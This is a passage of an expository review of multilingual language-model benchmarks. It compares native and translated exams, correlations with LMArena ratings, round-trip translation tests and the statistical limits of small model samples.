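Fabbri and colleagues also had people translate the mathematics and tradition questions into English. Average scores on the mathematics questions rose by 19.1 points for those translated from Spanish and 12.5 for Chinese, but only 1.0 for French. The researchers suggest that models recall the necessary local facts more easily in English. The filter probably explains part of the gain, because it selected questions that models had failed in the original language without checking whether they also failed them in English. It can't explain all of it, because the tradition questions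 went through the same filter and their scores changed little, falling by 5.0 points for French and rising by 3.5 for Spanish and 1.4 for Chinese.

### Translating local exams into English

Translating native questions into English gives the same question in two languages, as translating MMLU does, but the content is local. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) presents a new collection of more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, including 32 African and 14 Indian ones. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English. It also sorted the questions by type, and agreed with human reviewers on 76% of those they checked.

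The table gives each model's accuracy in the original language, followed by its accuracy in English. Llama is an older, much smaller model.

| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as mathematics | 81.1% / 75.5% | 77.0% / 76.0% | 37.5% / 53.8% |
| Answer varies by country, such as speed limits | 77.7% / 69.7% | 75.9% / 67.7% | 36.9% / 43.6% |
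| Widely documented local facts, such as major historical events | 86.4% / 81.7% | 83.3% / 82.2% | 38.4% / 57.6% |
| Facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices | 75.2% / 63.3% | 67.0% / 60.8% | 29.5% / 35.4% |
| All | 79.7% / 71.2% | 74.5% / 70.2% | 34.7% / 47.0% |

Llama does much better in English, even in mathematics, so its main problem is reading the other languages. Gemini and Claude do better in the original languages. They may retrieve local facts more easily in the language in which those facts appeared in training. But Gemini also loses 5.6 points in English on questions with the same answer everywhere, which suggests that some translations are faulty or that its training data included the original exams.

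Subtracting that loss, as a rough correction, reduces Gemini's advantage in the original language on facts from local sources from 11.9 points to 6.3, and Claude's from 6.2 to 5.2. Even these figures may be too high, since a folk practice is harder to translate than an equation. For speed limits and similar rules, a simpler explanation is that a question in Greek suggests the reader is in Greece, and an English translation can lose that clue.

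All the models did worse on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. This is partly true by definition, because Romanou and colleagues classed a fact as local if major English reference works didn't reliably cover it. But the drop was 11.2 points for Gemini and 16.3 for Claude, so a model that knows a country's famous events may be much less reliable about its food or music.

On 13.6% of the collection's questions about local facts, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such failures. The models had most likely never learned the facts, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so someone who knows the country should check these questions first.

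The overall ranking was also least reliable for some of the smaller languages. It agreed least with the rankings in the African languages Oromo, Tangale, Jju and Ewe, and in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. Gemini had the highest overall average but came first in only 55 of the 91 languages. In all but eight of the other 36, the winner's lead was small enough that it could be due to chance.

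## Comparisons with users' ratings: do multilingual scores measure language ability?

A model can understand every word of a Thai school exam and still fail it because it doesn't know the answers. Its score may therefore show how much it knows but very little about how well it handles Thai. MMLU's questions on virology and tax law would be a poor test of a person's English for the same reason. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of longer conversations in European languages, argues that native exams such as INCLUDE measure recall of knowledge rather than use of the language.

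To test the objection, researchers need another measure of how well models serve people in a language. They usually use LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and publishes separate ratings for several languages.

### Six models of similar strength

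Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, three large open models. They tested each in a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, and a version that doesn't. They chose models of similar strength because large differences in size can make almost any two tests agree.

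The six models were tested on INCLUDE and MT-AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems translated into many languages. Skorobogat and colleagues then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro (in English) | 0.83 |
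| INCLUDE and LMArena | −0.26 |
| MT-AIME24 and AIME25 (English mathematics) | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24 and LMArena | −0.09 |
| Round-trip translation and LMArena | 0.94 |

The models ranked similarly on INCLUDE and on an English knowledge test, but their INCLUDE ranking was only weakly related to users' votes. Skorobogat and colleagues concluded that INCLUDE mainly measures factual recall and MT-AIME24 mainly measures mathematics.

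Their best evidence comes from comparing models with and without thinking. The thinking versions did far better on both tests, by more than 20 points on MT-AIME24, but LMArena users often rated them no higher. Extra reasoning helps a model solve an equation or rule out a wrong option, but is unlikely to improve its command of a language such as French.

Thinking may also explain most of the 0.83 correlation. If all three thinking versions ranked above all three non-thinking versions on both INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro, the correlation would average 0.77 even with random ordering within each group.

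Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the errors that Qwen3-235B's thinking version made in 11 languages. On INCLUDE, most errors were factual, and in Bengali and Chinese more than 96% came from gaps in knowledge rather than misreading the question. On MT-AIME24, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a reasoning error. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

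These findings are convincing for a strong model in languages it reads well. For a weaker model, language can be the main obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did much better on the INCLUDE-2.0 questions when they were translated into English, so many of its errors in the original languages can't have been due to missing knowledge. Even Qwen3-235B scored less than half as high on MMLU-ProX in Wolof as in English, so it evidently had the knowledge to answer many questions it got wrong in Wolof.

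The objection is therefore much stronger against a score in one language than against the gap between a model's scores on the same questions in two languages. A score of 70% in Thai could reflect almost any mixture of knowledge and language ability. If the same model scores 90% in English, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the lower Thai score, although poor translation of the questions might.

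### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose testing translation instead of knowledge. In round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into another language and then back into English. An AI judge compares the two English texts, so it doesn't need to know the other language.

The judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100, so a single critical error fails it. For the comparison with LMArena, the models translated texts into and out of Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Ranking the six models by the share of their translations that passed gave almost exactly the same order as LMArena users' ratings.

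The full benchmark, Lost in Translation, is much harder. It sends 200 texts through eight chains of four languages each before returning them to English. One chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of the time on the three chains of well-resourced languages, but 59.2% on the African and South American chains. The next best model on those two chains passed 32.0% of the time. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B fell from 67.7% to 0.2%.

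The chains exaggerate how badly a model handles any one language. If a text has an 80% chance of surviving each of four languages, it has only a 41% chance of surviving them all:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A chain also can't show where the meaning was lost. Qwen passed no texts on the South American chain, but it may have failed only on Quechua and Guarani and handled Spanish and Portuguese well.

An older criticism of round-trip translation is that a bad translation can come back as good English, because the model corrects its own mistakes when translating back. To check this, Skorobogat and colleagues ran 60 extra sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone through the same chains of translations. The models ranked much as they had on the main test, and the stronger ones tended to keep awkward phrasing when translating back into English rather than correct it. But the score still depends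 only on the English at either end, so a model could pass even if its Quechua would sound stilted to a Quechua speaker.

### What six models can show

The correlation of 0.94 sounds almost perfect, but with six models it is also the second-highest value possible. For rankings without ties, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. If the rankings differ only in that two neighbours have swapped places, two models have a d of 1 and the rest have 0, so Σd² = 2:

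ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94

Six models can be ordered in 720 ways. One matches the LMArena ranking exactly, and five others differ from it by a swap of two neighbouring models. A random order therefore has a probability of 6/720, or 0.008, of coming within one such swap of the ranking, which is the p-value that Skorobogat and colleagues report.

That calculation treats the six models as independent, but they are two versions each of three models. If the two versions of each model were always next to each other in both rankings, only 48 orders would be possible. Four of those would give a correlation of at least 0.94, so the p-value would be 4/48, or about 0.08. The true p-value probably lies between this one and the earlier one.

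The −0.26 for INCLUDE is much weaker evidence. Of the 720 possible orders of the six models, 237 give a correlation at least that far below zero, so a random order would do so with a probability of about 0.33. A rough 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.9 to 0.7, so INCLUDE could still agree with users fairly well. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that six models are few. They present the correlations as a contrast in direction and interpret them alongside the error analysis and the effect of thinking.

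The choice of languages also limits the result. All seven are well resourced, and these models probably write all of them competently. If the models know languages like French and Japanese about equally well, their INCLUDE ranking will mostly reflect knowledge rather than language ability. The six models might rank quite differently in a language with fewer resources, such as Amharic.

LMArena ratings also measure more than language ability. Visitors vote for the reply they prefer, and they can prefer it for its correctness, clear layout or friendly tone as easily as for its grammar. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, sorted 10,000 requests in each of six languages from LMArena and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Writing tasks made up 30 to 45% of them. Programming accounted for 17% of the Russian requests and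 6% of the German ones, so a model's Russian rating depends partly on how well it programs.

A low correlation with LMArena is therefore better evidence that a test fails to measure what LMArena's visitors want than that it fails to measure language ability. Writing is the most common kind of request, but when Wu and colleagues reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented non-English tests, they found that 66.5% had models only classify or choose answers, while 23.5% had them only generate text.

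### Thirty smaller models

Wu and colleagues also compared LMArena ratings with test scores for 30 open models in five languages. These are the rank correlations for three of the languages:

| Test | Chinese | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Global-MMLU | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
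| MMLU, Okapi translation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

They also tested the models on CMMLU, the collection of Chinese exam questions, and the scores had a correlation of 0.68 with Chinese users' ratings. From this they concluded that scores on native tests correlate with users' ratings much better than scores on translated ones do, and that translating English benchmarks is not enough.

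That is a broad conclusion to draw from one native test in one language. ARC was translated as part of the same Okapi collection as MMLU, yet it agreed with Chinese users' ratings better (0.82) than CMMLU did. Translation therefore can't be the main reason for MMLU's low figures. The subjects, the difficulty of the questions or how the models answered may matter more. With 30 models, the rough 95% intervals are wide, at 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.15 to 0.72 for Global-MMLU. The difference is probably more reliable than that overlap suggests, because the same models were scored on both tests, but the comparison needs repeating in other languages.

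Wu and colleagues also note that Global-MMLU scores match users' ratings slightly better than scores on Okapi's version of MMLU, which they attribute to human translation. The advantage is at most 0.03 in any language, far too small to support that explanation. Global-MMLU's French and Spanish versions are also mostly unedited machine translation.

Statistical evidence this weak is common in the field. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes a paper in which researchers at Cohere and Google found that many multilingual evaluations use fewer than 500 prompts per language and rarely test for statistical significance.

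The ratings that Wu and colleagues published also help show how much LMArena ratings reflect a model's ability in each language. If users rewarded only general ability, the 30 models should rank in nearly the same order in every language. The rank correlation is 0.97 between French and German, but only 0.72 between Chinese and Spanish. Qwen1.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranks 9th in Chinese and 24th in Spanish. Some of the difference is noise in the votes, but a drop this large suggests that users noticed how well the model handled their language.

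### Models that talk to themselves

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, provide evidence on the other side. They tested whether a model can communicate in a language by having two copies of it work together on a task, in three different games:

- **Easy Twenty Questions:** one copy knows a secret word, and the other has to find it in a list of 100 by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions in the language under test.
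- **MCQ Conversation:** one copy sees a passage and the other sees a multiple-choice question about it. The second copy may ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing an answer.
- **Code Reconstruction:** one copy describes a short computer program in the language under test, and the other rebuilds the program from the description.

A simple program checks whether the word, answer or code is right, so the method needs no human or AI judge. Another program checks that the models used the required language.

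Song and colleagues ran the games with eight models in 30 languages. Accuracy on the three games correlated with Global-MMLU scores at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.86. Models that did well on translated exam questions could generally also hold a useful conversation. The "above 0.75" in the paper's summary covers every pair of tests they compared, so it understates the agreement with Global-MMLU.

The games also have weaknesses. Clumsy Yoruba earns full marks if the other copy of the model understands it, and that copy may understand phrasing that would confuse a Yoruba speaker. The instructions and the yes-or-no replies were in English. Song and colleagues examined 160 conversations in English and Korean by hand, but they had no comprehensive human evaluation across the 30 languages.

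### Why the correlations disagree

A translated mathematics test correlates with users' ratings at up to 0.86 in Wu and colleagues' data, while another correlates at −0.09 in Skorobogat and colleagues' data. The second test has harder mathematics, but the studies differ more in their range of models.

Suppose two tests each measure a model's general strength plus something specific to that test, such as language ability, answer format or luck. Let S be the standard deviation of general strength among the models, and E the standard deviation of the specific part, which is the same size in both tests and unrelated between them. The expected correlation between the two tests is

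r = S² / (S² + E²)

If E is 10 points, the same tests give a correlation of 400/500 = 0.80 when the models vary widely (S is 20 points), but 25/125 = 0.20 when the models are of similar strength (S is 5 points).

Wu and colleagues' models range from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their Chinese ratings range from 1018 to 1279, which means the top model would win about 82% of votes against the bottom one. Song and colleagues' eight models range from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o. In samples like these, the larger models do better at nearly everything, so a high correlation between two tests is weak evidence that both measure language ability.

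Comparing models of similar strength removes most of that shared advantage, so Skorobogat and colleagues chose the right kind of comparison for their question. But it also makes the results depend more on chance, and six models are too few to average that out. Comparing thirty models of similar strength, some of them much better than others in particular languages, would be far more informative.

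Song and colleagues' result does have one advantage, because the languages they tested varied as much as the models. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 53.9% of its Twenty Questions games in high-resource languages and 11.0% in low-resource ones. Global-MMLU asks the same questions in every language, so if a model scores lower in Yoruba than in Spanish on both tests, the likely cause is its weaker Yoruba. Global-MMLU can therefore detect large differences in language ability, even if it is a poor guide to which of two strong models writes better French.

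### Translation quality from German to Fijian

The most detailed evidence on low-resource languages comes from the translation company RWS. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 100 English sentences translated into each of 29 languages and back, and scored each language separately. One example, "He thinks he's a real Casanova, but he's more of a Walter Mitty", loses its point if either name disappears.

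Three AI judges rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived each round-trip translation, and Burkert and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They also had three professional linguists rate 300 of the translations. The judges' average rating correlated with the linguists' at 0.78. Agreement was as good for low-resource languages as for the others, since both groups were comparing English with English.

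On the harder half of the sentences, the 53 models averaged 0.88 in German, 0.87 in French, 0.31 in Guarani and 0.29 in Fijian. Fijian's score corresponds to a rating of about 2.2 out of 5, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

The scores closely follow how much text each language has on the web. Their correlation with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is 0.86. The correlation is almost as high among the 19 languages outside the Indo-European family (0.84), so European languages' resemblance to English doesn't fully explain it. Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 although it makes up only 0.003% of the archive. Burkert and colleagues suggest that translated documents help, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union.

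These results make the seven languages in the LMArena comparison look even less representative. Six of them are in M-GATE's best-resourced group, and the seventh, Russian, isn't in the test. But models have improved most in low-resource languages. The average score in these languages trended up from 0.33 for older models to 0.51 for newer ones, and the best recent models reach about 0.74.

Reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made. In Skorobogat and colleagues' results, the thinking version scored higher overall in five of seven pairs and only about one point lower in the other two, although they state that reasoning often hurts translation. Thinking lowered scores on informal text in four of the seven pairs, so slang may be an exception. If reasoning does improve translation, a thinking model's higher score on a multilingual exam may be due in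 small part to better language ability.

M-GATE also tests grammar, with 100 sentences per language, half of them containing an error. One Finnish example gives "to Thailand" as *Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*. Linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five models got wrong, and this selection lowered scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. But models that scored near chance on these sentences scored 0.68 to 0.94 on errors not selected for difficulty.

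Models' grammar and translation scores correlated at only 0.56. The GPT-5 models ranked among the best at translation but were weak on grammar, while Mistral's models ranked among the worst at translation but in the upper half on grammar. Even a test of language rather than knowledge may therefore measure the wrong ability, so someone who wants a model to proofread Finnish should test it on proofreading.
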